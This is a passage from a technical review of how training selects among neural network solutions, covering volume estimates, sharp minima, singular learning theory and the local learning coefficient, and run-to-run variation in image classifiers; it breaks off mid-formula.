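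They also started SGD from networks found by guess and check, which already classified every training example correctly. SGD almost always improved their test accuracy, and the final networks did not differ noticeably from those of ordinary SGD runs. So in these experiments SGD moves from typical solutions to better ones that occupy little volume. This directly contradicts the volume claim, but only for tiny datasets, because guess and check becomes impractical on larger ones. A learner that labels at random fits 32 two-class examples about once in 4.3 billion guesses, and each additional example doubles that number.

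### Measuring volume without guessing

Physicists have methods for estimating volumes far too small to find by guessing. In the Wang–Landau algorithm, which Pakman and colleagues use, $g(a,q)$ is the volume of weight space with training accuracy $a$ and test accuracy $q$. The algorithm starts with a crude estimate of $g$ and takes a random walk through weight space. It accepts a move from $(a,q)$ to $(a',q')$ with probability

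$$\min\left(1,\frac{g(a,q)}{g(a',q')}\right),$$

so it favours combinations that it currently estimates to be rare. After each step, it multiplies the estimate for its current combination by a factor greater than 1, which discourages it from returning. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, the factor moves closer to 1 and the walk continues. Once the estimates settle, their ratios give the relative volumes.

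*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied the algorithm to a small fully connected network that classified points in a spiral pattern. Among weight settings with no training errors, those with the most volume had very high test accuracy, and the accuracy rose with depth.

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied several classification and regression tasks with more training data. They combined a related sampling method with molecular dynamics, which treats the weights as moving particles. In many of their models, the test performance with the most volume at low training loss was equal to or better than what carefully tuned SGD achieved. They call this the high-entropy advantage, where entropy means the logarithm of the volume. In the 2026 journal version, they report that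 the advantage is larger in narrower networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one example it disappears when the network is wide enough.

These results support the volume claim but not a strong form of the sampling claim. If SGD sampled solutions in proportion to their volume, it would perform as well as the typical solution. Where the typical solution is better than SGD, the density ratio must be higher for worse solutions.

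Equal test accuracy doesn't show that two methods find the same networks. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) uses modular arithmetic to compare high-entropy networks with networks trained by AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Both generalized well at first. After both had memorized additional noisy data, the high-entropy networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%.

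### Gradient training and random sampling with 30 to 600 examples

Peleg and Hein used very little data, and their results contradicted the volume claim, while Yang and colleagues used more data and got results that supported it. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference, so they studied amounts in between. They used networks whose weights can only be $+1$ or $-1$, so volume can be measured by counting weight settings. Their base network has 75,958 weights and therefore $2^{75{,}958}$ possible settings.

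The tasks were the ten-class versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with 30, 300 or 600 training examples. Random labels would fit 600 ten-class examples with probability $10^{-600}$, so guess and check was infeasible. Pakman and colleagues ran several Wang–Landau walks in parallel, and the longest calculation took 645 hours. They found the test accuracy at which perfect-fit networks had the most volume. Because the volume falls rapidly on both sides of that peak, a random perfect-fit network would almost always have an accuracy close to it.

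For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, a method that keeps a real-valued copy of each weight and uses only its sign to compute outputs. The table gives gradient training's advantage in test accuracy, in percentage points, for gradient descent on the full dataset (GD) and for SGD.

| Dataset and network | GD, 30 | GD, 300 | GD, 600 | SGD, 30 | SGD, 300 | SGD, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
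| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

All twelve gaps are smaller with 600 examples than with 30, but four of them grow between 300 and 600. Three of those increases are about one point or less, well within the variation between training runs. The fourth is 4.3 points, for full-batch training of the deeper network on MNIST, where accuracy also varied by several points between runs.

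The trend also depends on how we measure gradient descent's advantage. On MNIST, the base network's error falls from 71.5% with 30 examples to 25.0% with 600 under random sampling, and from 41.3% to 11.5% under full-batch gradient descent. The gap in accuracy shrinks, which is partly unavoidable when both methods approach 100%, but the ratio of random sampling's error to gradient descent's grows from 1.7 to 2.2. On Fashion-MNIST, that ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4.

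Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This could plausibly reconcile the earlier results, but it requires extrapolation. With 600 examples, gradient training still leads by 5 to 14 points, whereas Yang and colleagues found that typical solutions were at least as good as SGD's. The two sets of experiments also differ in architecture, in tasks and in whether the weights are continuous. Random sampling improved with width in these binary networks but not in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

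### Width and depth in matrix factorization

Alexander and colleagues proved results about guess and check in a simpler model, matrix factorization. The task is to recover an unknown matrix $W^*$ of low rank from measurements $y_i=\langle A_i,W^*\rangle$, each of which is a weighted sum of its entries. There are fewer measurements than entries, so infinitely many matrices fit them. The model is a product of $d$ weight matrices,

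$$W=W_d\,\sigma(W_{d-1}\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W_1))),$$

where $\sigma$ is an activation function applied to each entry. The width $k$ is the size of the inner matrices, and it is large enough not to restrict the rank of $W$. The generalization loss measures the error of $W$ only in directions that the measurements do not touch.

A two-by-two matrix illustrates the effect of width. Suppose all four entries of $W^*$ are 1, and the measurements reveal every entry except the bottom right one. A matrix of rank one has proportional rows, so anyone who knows that the rank is one can infer that the missing entry is 1. Guess and check has to get this information from the prior. With two layers and no activation function, each entry of $W$ is a sum of $k$ random products. As $k$ grows, the four entries become independent Gaussians with mean zero, so keeping only the draws in which the three known entries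 are close to 1 doesn't change the distribution of the missing entry.

The theorem on width generalizes this argument. For any thresholds $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}$, as $k$ tends to infinity,

$$\Pr(L_{\text{gen}}<\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}\mid L_{\text{train}}<\varepsilon_{\text{train}})-\Pr(L_{\text{gen}}<\varepsilon_{\text{gen}})\to0.$$

Guess and check therefore becomes no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. For Gaussian weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt k$.

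The theorem requires an antisymmetric activation function, such as the identity or tanh. Each column of $W$ is the output of an ordinary network for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Any two of these inputs are perpendicular, and with an antisymmetric activation their outputs become independent as the width grows. With ReLU, the outputs stay correlated, so one column carries some information about another. In the earlier wide-network example, their covariance was $1/\pi$.

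Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions more than others at every step, and the differences compound. The largest singular value of the product soon becomes much larger than the rest, so the product is close to rank one. In the example, such a prior would push the missing entry towards 1.

The theorem on depth assumes that $W^*$ has rank one and norm one, that the activation is the identity and that the prior is Gaussian, rescaled so that the product of the weight matrices has norm one. The measurements must also approximately preserve the size of every matrix of rank two or less, which ensures that two different matrices of rank one can't give the same results. Under these conditions, there is a constant $c$ such that

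$$\Pr(L_{\text{gen}}\ge c\,\varepsilon_{\text{train}}\mid L_{\text{train}}<\varepsilon_{\text{train}})=O(1/d).$$

A sufficiently deep model thus generalizes almost perfectly under guess and check. The result depends on the target having rank one, because the deep prior is strongly biased toward rank-one matrices. It doesn't cover targets of higher rank. This match between prior and target may partly explain why depth helps here but harmed guess and check on images.

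Experiments on five-by-five matrices with 15 measurements agreed with both theorems. Gradient descent from small starting weights generalized well at every width and depth with identity and tanh activations, but less well with Leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU with a small slope for negative inputs.

Alexander and colleagues combine the width theorem with an earlier result on gradient descent to give what they believe is the first proof that guess and check can generalize worse than gradient descent. The earlier result covers two-layer networks without an activation function and requires starting weights whose variance shrinks at least as fast as $k^{-13.5}$. The width theorem keeps the variance parameter fixed, so the proof compares the two methods under different initialization distributions.

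In infinitely wide networks with the identity activation, standard-sized starting weights and no biases, ordinary training agrees with the posterior. Gradient descent would then leave the missing entry at its random initial value and do no better than guess and check. If guess and check instead used an extremely narrow Gaussian prior at a fixed width, nearly all accepted draws would have close to the smallest sum of squared weights that fits the data, because such a prior makes larger weights far less likely. In a two-layer linear model, that also favours low-rank matrices. The theorem therefore shows that small-weight gradient descent can beat guess and check with an ordinary prior, but it leaves open how the two compare when they share one $\mu_0$.

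The width theorem also holds the training threshold fixed as the width grows, so at each width, a small enough threshold might still make guess and check generalize well. Both theorems contain unspecified constants, so they don't establish how wide or deep a model must be before the effects appear.

### The local volume of a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose measure the volume around a single trained network, which they call the anchor. They estimate the probability, under $\mu_0$, of the region in which the network behaves almost like the anchor. They measure the difference in behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two networks' predicted probabilities, averaged over a set of inputs, and usually set the cutoff at 0.01 nats. The region includes only points that a straight line from the anchor can reach without exceeding the cutoff. The local learning coefficient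 describes only how fast such a volume shrinks as the cutoff falls.

The estimator picks a random direction $u$ and searches for the distance $r(u)$ at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. For a network with $n$ weights, the ordinary volume of the region is

$$\mathrm{vol}=\frac{|S^{n-1}|}{n}\,\mathbb E_u\!\left[r(u)^n\right],$$

where $|S^{n-1}|$ is the surface area of the unit sphere. Averaging $r(u)^n$ over many random directions estimates the right side. Some weights have no effect on behaviour at all, which makes the ordinary volume infinite, so Scherlis and Belrose weight each point by the density of $\mu_0$.

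The average is correct in principle, but an estimate from random samples is almost always far too small. Because $r(u)$ is raised to the power $n$, nearly all of the average comes from a few directions in which the region extends very far, and random sampling almost never finds them. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions that extends a distance of 1 along half its axes and 10 along the others. Its volume is proportional to the product of these lengths, $10^{500}$. A random direction has components along all the axes, and the short axes limit how far the region extends in that direction. The typical distance is about 1.407, which gives $1.407^{1000}\approx10^{148}$. The estimate is too small by about 350 orders of magnitude, and a few more samples would barely change it.

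By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of $10^m$ or more is at most $10^{-m}$. The estimate is therefore a reliable lower limit, and of two versions of the estimator, the one that gives the larger volume is almost certainly more accurate.

Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling long directions more often and correcting for this in the average. They multiply $u$ by a matrix $P$ with determinant 1, which stretches space along directions where behaviour changes slowly, and divide each term by $|Pu|^n$. For the ellipsoid, the ideal $P$ would turn the region into a sphere, and every sample would give the exact volume. For large networks, they build $P$ from the running averages of squared gradients that Adam already stores. This choice of $P$ raised the estimates substantially, though nobody knows how far they are from the true volumes. Surprisingly,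 in a small network, a $P$ built from the full Hessian hardly helped, while one built from its diagonal worked well.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability of drawing a network that behaves like the trained one is

$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6\times10^8}},$$

or one in 1 followed by 360 million zeros. The comparison of behaviour used 20 passages of text. The figure amounts to a factor of about $10^{-12}$ per weight, which is finer than the relative precision of the 32-bit numbers that computers commonly use for weights. The true volume may therefore be much larger, or many trained weights may lie where $\mu_0$ has very little density. Reordered copies of the network would add almost nothing, since even a layer of 1,000 units has only about $10^{2568}$ orderings.

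The number estimates $\mu_0(A)$, the probability under $\mu_0$ of one small region $A$. The density term in the decomposition remains unmeasured, so we cannot infer how often training would produce such a network, which is a probability under $\mu_T$. Scherlis and Belrose suggest instead estimating the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. That volume would be almost exactly the behaviour's probability under $\mu_T$, but they leave the calculation to future work.

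Scherlis and Belrose also compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one. Both had 3.4 million weights and learned CIFAR-10, but the poisoned network's loss had an extra term that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. It fitted the clean training data but generalized worse. At the end of training, its local volume was smaller than the ordinary network's, even when they measured behaviour only on clean images.

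This fits the volume hypothesis, since it suggests that solutions that generalize badly occupy smaller regions. However, the poisoned network had the larger volume until about 30,000 steps into training. The experiment also compares only two individual networks, whereas the hypothesis concerns the total volume of all regions of each kind, and there might be many more regions of the poisoned kind.

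### Sharp minima and the size of the dataset

Poisoned networks generalize badly and have small volumes, but networks that generalize unusually well can also have small volumes. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on datasets of different sizes and measured all their volumes using the loss on the smallest dataset. They used an older version of the random-direction estimator, which measures ordinary volume instead of probability under $\mu_0$, with 500 directions and usually a loss cutoff of 0.1.

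On MNIST, a network trained on 60 examples reached a test accuracy of 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for one trained on all 60,000. Both kinds of network fit the 60 examples, but the less accurate ones occupied regions of much larger volume in the loss landscape of those examples. The more accurate networks occupied small, sharp regions that training on the 60 examples never found. Adding data shrinks or removes the large regions until the regions around the better solutions are relatively large.

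These findings support the sampling claim for images, because training repeatedly ended in larger regions than the alternatives tested. They also count against the idea that the largest solutions generalize best. On this account, volume explains the limited accuracy of networks trained on small datasets as well as the success of those trained on large ones.

In the image tasks, the largest distance from the trained network to the edge of its region fell as a power of the number of training examples. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the exponent was $-0.18$, so ten times as much data reduced the distance by about a third. In a network with 100,000 weights, the same reduction in distance would reduce the estimated volume by about 18,000 orders of magnitude.

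The pattern did not hold everywhere. On modular arithmetic and on a two-dimensional task with points arranged in a spiral, networks trained on a fairly large dataset sometimes had smaller volumes than networks trained on even more data. These differences were small compared with the variation between seeds. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions could together have more volume than a few large ones. Their explanation is consistent with the hypothesis, but it also means that no one can refute the hypothesis by measuring single regions without also counting them.

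Networks trained on modular arithmetic also show grokking, in which test accuracy stays low long after the network has fitted the training data, then rises sharply. Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 epochs. The training loss hardly changed, but the volume shrank steadily while test accuracy went from poor to good. They argue that training finds large regions first because they are easier to find. If so, the probability of ending in a region depends on when training stops, and measuring the region's volume under $\mu_0$ cannot capture that dependence.

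## Degenerate solutions and singular learning theory

The low-loss volume around a solution shrinks as the loss threshold falls. It shrinks more slowly where the loss is flat, or nearly flat, in many directions. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory proves that this rate helps determine where the Bayesian posterior concentrates as the amount of data grows. There is no such theorem for SGD. The evidence that training behaves similarly consists of correlations, mostly in small networks, and derivations whose assumptions ordinary training doesn't meet.

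### Degeneracy and the local learning coefficient

A solution is degenerate if the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic in some direction, or doesn't rise at all. For example, the losses $\theta^2$ and $\theta^4$ both have their minimum at zero, but $\theta^2$ is below $10^{-4}$ only for $\theta$ between $-0.01$ and $0.01$, while $\theta^4$ is below it for $\theta$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. The table also includes a weight that can take any value from $-1$ to $1$ without changing the loss.

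| Loss | Width of the low-loss interval at $10^{-4}$ | Width at $10^{-8}$ | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta^2$ | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 1/2 |
| $\theta^4$ | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

For a threshold $\varepsilon$, the widths are $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and 2. The exponent of $\varepsilon$ is the local learning coefficient, written $\lambda$. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it for networks with any number of weights. They use the population loss, which is the average loss over all possible data instead of over a training set. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the weights near a minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than $\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$,

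$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. If $m=1$, halving the threshold divides the volume by $2^\lambda$.

A minimum with positive curvature in all $d$ directions has $\lambda=d/2$. Making the loss flat along one of these directions lowers $\lambda$ by 1/2, and making it quartic lowers $\lambda$ by 1/4. The multiplicity $m$ exceeds 1 at some points where sets of solutions cross. For example, if the product model $uv$ has target 0 instead of 1, its solutions are the two axes, which cross at the origin. Every solution has $\lambda=1/2$, but at the origin $m=2$, so the volume there has an extra logarithmic factor.

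Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves $\lambda$ unchanged. This is useful for a measure of complexity, but it means $\lambda$ alone can't predict the result of gradient descent, which can depend on the coordinates. In linear regression with two weights, rescaling one weight changed the distribution of the final weights, but it would not change $\lambda$.

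### The free-energy expansion

For a region $W$ of weight space and $n$ data points, the free energy is

$$F_n(W)=-\log\int_W e^{-nL_n(\theta)}\,\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on those points and $\varphi$ is the density of the prior. The posterior probability of $W$ is proportional to $e^{-F_n(W)}$, so the posterior favours the region with the lowest free energy. If $\theta^*$ is the best solution in $W$, Watanabe's expansion is

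$$F_n(W)=nL_n(\theta^*)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1),$$

where the last term stays bounded in probability as $n$ grows.

A rough argument gives the first two terms. Excess loss $\delta$ multiplies a weight setting's density by $e^{-n\delta}$ relative to $\theta^*$. This factor is close to 1 when $\delta$ is well below $1/n$ and close to 0 when $\delta$ is well above it. The integral is therefore about $e^{-nL_n(\theta^*)}$ times the volume $V(1/n)$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$ when $m=1$. Taking the negative logarithm gives $nL_n(\theta^*)+\lambda\log n$.

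The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes complexity. The first grows faster with $n$, so the preferred solution can change as $n$ increases. Suppose a simple solution has loss 0.11 and $\lambda=10$, and a complex one has loss 0.10 and $\lambda=20$. The table compares them using only the first two terms.

| Data points $n$ | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complex solution | More probable solution |
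|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 179.1 | 238.2 | Simple, by a factor of $e^{59}$ |
| 10,000 | 1,192.1 | 1,184.2 | Complex, by a factor of about 2,700 |
| 100,000 | 11,115.1 | 10,230.3 | Complex, by a factor of $e^{885}$ |

At about 9,100 data points, the posterior moves fairly abruptly from one region to the other, even if the two are far apart in weight space.

This theorem is about the posterior, so it does not involve a learning rate, starting point or number of steps, and $n$ is the number of data points, not training time. It requires a bounded region of weights and a real-analytic loss, meaning that the loss equals its power series near each point. The kinks of ReLU units can violate this condition. If the prior density is positive near the solutions, the shape of the prior affects only the bounded term. By contrast, in the model studied by Woodworth and colleagues, the scale of the starting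 weights determined which function gradient flow learned.

The expansion describes the limit of large $n$, and in a network with many weights the neglected constant can outweigh $\lambda$ for any realistic amount of data. Suppose one minimum has curvature 1 in all 1,000 directions, so that $\lambda=500$. Another has curvature 2 in 998 directions and is flat over a square of side 1 in the other two, so that $\lambda=499$. The second minimum has the lower $\lambda$, but its volume is larger only at thresholds below about $5\times10^{-149}$. A dataset would need more than $10^{148}$ points before the posterior favoured it.

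### Estimating the coefficient

Mathematicians know the exact value of $\lambda$ only for a few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for any polynomial loss, but only with two weights. For larger models, Lau and colleagues introduced an estimator. It samples weights near a solution $\theta^*$ from the density proportional to

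$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(\theta)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2\right),\qquad\beta=\frac1{\log n},$$

and measures how far the average loss of the samples exceeds the loss at $\theta^*$:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\mathbb E[L_n(\theta)]-L_n(\theta^*)\right).$$

The term with $\gamma$ keeps the samples close to $\theta^*$. If that term is negligible, the formula is exact for the losses $\theta^2$ and $\theta^4$. Under a density proportional to $e^{-a\theta^{2k}}$, the average of $a\theta^{2k}$ is $1/(2k)$ for any positive $a$, which gives 1/2 for $\theta^2$ and 1/4 for $\theta^4$.

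In large networks, the samples come from Langevin dynamics with minibatch gradients. *From Global to Local* restates a theorem of Watanabe that the estimator is unbiased in the limit of large $n$, provided that the samples follow the posterior exactly. The usual convergence proofs for these samplers don't guarantee exact sampling. Many assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly with the weights. In a deep linear network with $N$ layers and a squared loss, the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so the assumption fails for two or more layers.

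Deep linear networks are also the best test of the estimator, because there is a formula for their exact coefficients. Lau and colleagues found that the estimates were close to the exact values in networks with up to 100 million weights, which shows that size alone doesn't make the estimator inaccurate. The result is weaker evidence that the estimator is accurate for transformers and image classifiers, because their nonlinear units change the geometry of the solutions.

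Nobody knows the true value for those networks, so Lau and colleagues only compared estimates within one architecture, the image classifier ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. Networks trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum tended to have lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though most reached a training loss of zero. The free-energy expansion can't explain this correlation, because the posterior doesn't depend on any of these settings. If the estimates are right, the optimizer itself moves the training-induced distribution towards more degenerate solutions.

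The estimates also depend on the sampler's settings. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of $157\pm57$ for a whole small network, using fixed settings that transferred poorly to it. The estimate for a single block of the network was $147\pm2$. The estimate for one inactive unit was negative at every setting tried, although $\lambda$ is always positive. A negative estimate means the samples had a lower average loss than $\theta^*$, which can happen if $\theta^*$ isn't a minimum or the sampler is inaccurate.

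Compression can partly check estimates of $\lambda$ for larger models. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that, if the model can represent the true distribution, some code can describe $n$ data points with about $\lambda\log n$ more than the minimum length. They then compressed Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits. Models with higher estimates tended to tolerate less compression, and the relation was close to linear over much of training. The estimates therefore track how precisely a large model's weights have to be set. But a sampler with a consistent error, such as one that always returns half the true value, would give the same pattern, so it is reasonable to trust comparisons between checkpoints of one model more than the absolute values of the estimates.

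### Posterior transitions and training transitions in a toy model

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) compared the posterior with SGD in a network small enough for exact calculation. It receives six inputs, of which only one is nonzero at a time, compresses them into two hidden numbers and tries to reconstruct them:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b).$$

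The matrix $W$ has one column per input, and we can draw each column as an arrow in the plane. At the most important critical points, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the six inputs, and a hexagon represents all six.

| Critical point | Loss | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Pentagon with a positive sixth bias | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
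| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

At the pentagon, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias can vary without changing the loss. The hexagon fixes these three numbers, and each adds 1/2 to $\lambda$.

Chen and colleagues predicted that the posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 data points. When they sampled the posterior for ten datasets of each size, the switch came between 600 and 700. The first two terms of the expansion alone give about 445, so the lower-order terms probably matter at this size. Still, the experiment confirms the theory for the posterior of a tiny neural network.

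They then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 data points. The loss plateaued at values matching the known critical points, and when it dropped, the estimated $\lambda$ usually rose. Some runs moved between variants of a square, and others went from a square to a pentagon. Chen and colleagues never observed a transition from pentagon to hexagon, although the posterior for 1,000 points favours the hexagon. They suggest that a high barrier or a long distance between two regions can prevent a transition in training. Neither affects the posterior, which assigns probability to all regions at once.

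Chen and colleagues propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, in which every transition in training corresponds to a transition of the posterior between the same two regions at some $n$, but a posterior transition need not have a counterpart in training. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two. The paper's evidence about SGD is correlational, and the hypothesis remains a conjecture.

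Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't give the probability of any outcome of training. The experiments can't provide it either, because no run started from an ordinary initialization distribution. One set of runs started close to a square, and the other started from samples of the posterior for 100 data points.

The pattern of falling loss and rising complexity has another possible explanation. In deep linear networks, gradient descent from small initial weights moves from one saddle to the next and learns the largest components of the target first. The solution becomes more complex at each stage because the components grow at different rates, and this explanation does not involve the posterior.

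### Stages in transformer training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for similar stages in larger models. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights and estimated $\lambda$ throughout training. They placed a boundary between two stages wherever the estimates levelled off, then searched for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure within each stage.

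| Training steps | Change in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common longer sequences and begins to use the position of tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Forms attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text |

They found no significant change in the fifth and final stage. With other seeds, they divided training into similar stages. A second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. It first learned to ignore the examples, then to use them, and later became less reliable on unusually large inputs.

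The stages correlate with changes in the model, but Hoogland and colleagues chose what to measure after drawing the stage boundaries. Despite the paper's title, they leave to future work whether degeneracy causes the changes. They describe the link to the posterior as an analogy. In the free-energy expansion, transitions occur as the number of data points grows, whereas the transformers changed stage as the number of training steps grew. The theory also defines $\lambda$ at a minimum, and the weights are not at one for most of training. They report that the estimates of $\lambda$ were nonetheless stable if the samples stayed close enough to the current weights.

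Some results don't fit the analogy well. A posterior transition like the one in the free-energy example raises $\lambda$, but the estimate fell in the language model while the previous-token heads were forming, and in the regression model over two long stages. A lower $\lambda$ at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but no theory yet explains when training should simplify a network like this. Many weights in the regression model's normalization layers went to zero during those two stages, which may account for part of the fall there.

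### Attempts to extend the theory to SGD

Researchers who use singular learning theory generally acknowledge the gap. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) notes that SGD need not find the weights that are most probable under the posterior, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the relation to stages in SGD training conjectural.

One way to close the gap is to assume that SGD samples a posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats small-step SGD as Langevin dynamics, whose stationary distribution is a posterior at a temperature that depends on the learning rate and the batch size. The derivation assumes that the noise is equal in all directions and that training runs long enough to reach the stationary distribution, but ordinary minibatch training usually meets neither condition.

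Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, start instead from the observation that weights late in training often move more slowly than a random walk. In a language model with 1 million weights, the typical distance from the start grew roughly as $t^{0.33}$, compared with $t^{0.5}$ for a random walk. They compare this to a fluid seeping through porous rock, with $\lambda$ as the dimension of the pores, and write the exponent of $t$ as $d_s/(2\lambda)$, where $d_s$ describes how quickly SGD spreads. They derive that SGD locally samples a posterior at an adjusted temperature, provided that the batches are large, the noise is equally strong in all directions, and a steady state exists.

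The data support the slow movement better than the role of $\lambda$. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculate $d_s$ by multiplying the measured exponent by $2\lambda$, so a good fit shows only that the distance follows a power law. They also test the prediction that $d_s$ is at most $\lambda$, but under this definition, if $\lambda$ is constant, that is equivalent to predicting an exponent of at most 0.5.

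To compare SGD with the posterior directly, they trained many copies of a small network to separate two crescents of points. They grouped the final weights into clusters and compared how often SGD and posterior sampling ended in each. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After the temperature adjustment, the two distributions nearly matched, with a KL divergence of 0.009. But the adjustment contains a free length scale, and they chose its value by checking how well the distributions matched. The evidence is therefore a derivation that relies on strong assumptions and a fitted agreement on one small task.

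The most rigorous result, in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026), concerns Langevin dynamics that start at zero loss and receive equal noise in every direction, in the limit of a small learning rate. An example is the loss $x^4y^2$, which is zero on both axes. The loss grows quadratically with distance from the $x$-axis, so $\lambda=1/2$ there, and as the fourth power of distance from the $y$-axis, so $\lambda=1/4$ there.

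Suppose the process starts on the $x$-axis. As in other valleys of varying width, noise makes it drift towards the wider part, here the origin. Larsson's heuristic calculation gives an average drift of $-2/x$ in rescaled time, whose size grows without limit near the origin. The process reaches the origin, moves onto the $y$-axis and stays there. In general, Larsson expects such a process to move to more and more degenerate parts of the zero-loss set until it reaches the most degenerate part it can get to along a continuous path of solutions.

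Larsson proves a limit for the mathematical form that describes the motion on each part of the set. He does not prove that the process itself converges to this motion, or that the motions on different parts connect as expected. The loss must also be analytic. Here $\lambda$ describes the loss on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's theory uses the population loss.

The result doesn't carry over to ordinary SGD in a network that fits every target exactly, because minibatch noise disappears at the solutions. The theorem could be more relevant to training with persistent noise, such as label noise, but Larsson's methods don't yet cover noise whose strength varies with direction. Even for Langevin dynamics, the result assumes the process starts at a solution. The probability that training reaches one connected set of solutions rather than another still depends on the basins of attraction.

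## What repeated training runs show

Each training run with a new seed is a direct sample from $\mu_T$, so researchers can measure the distribution through repeated runs without a theory of basins or volumes. Runs of the same recipe usually reach almost the same accuracy on data that resembles the training data. On unfamiliar data, their accuracy can differ widely, and sometimes the runs split into groups that succeed and groups that fail. All this evidence comes from models that take little enough compute to train repeatedly. Even with these models, researchers can easily miss a rare outcome.

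### What a given number of runs can establish

If an outcome has probability $p$ in each run, the probability that it never occurs in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. This falls to 5% when $np=\ln20\approx3$, so if the outcome never occurs in $n$ runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its probability is below about $3/n$.

If an outcome never appears in 100 training runs, the upper limit on its probability is 3% at 95% confidence. An outcome with a probability of 1% would be absent from 100 runs 37% of the time, and ruling out a probability of 1% or more at the same confidence takes 299 runs without the outcome. Small samples also give imprecise estimates when the outcome does occur. Two occurrences in ten runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any probability from 2.5% to 56%.

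The bound applies only to the training recipe that produced the runs and to outcomes that someone tests for. If the test for an outcome misses half of its cases, the bound on that outcome's probability doubles.

### Image classifiers with nearly equal accuracy

Jordan trained a 9-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 seeds for each of several training lengths. The zero-epoch row describes untrained networks.

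| Epochs | Standard deviation of test accuracy | Best run minus worst run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 points | 13.2 points |
| 4 | 0.56 points | 6.6 points |
| 16 | 0.19 points | 1.7 points |
| 64 | 0.15 points | 1.4 points |

After 64 epochs the average accuracy was 94.42%, but some runs exceeded 95%. To test whether those networks were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The best quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other half, so their lead was almost entirely luck with particular images.

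Errors on different images were nearly independent across runs. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one difficult image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. Independence would imply that 21.97% got both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. If all errors on $m$ test images were independent, the test error would have variance

$$\frac1{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^m\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i),$$

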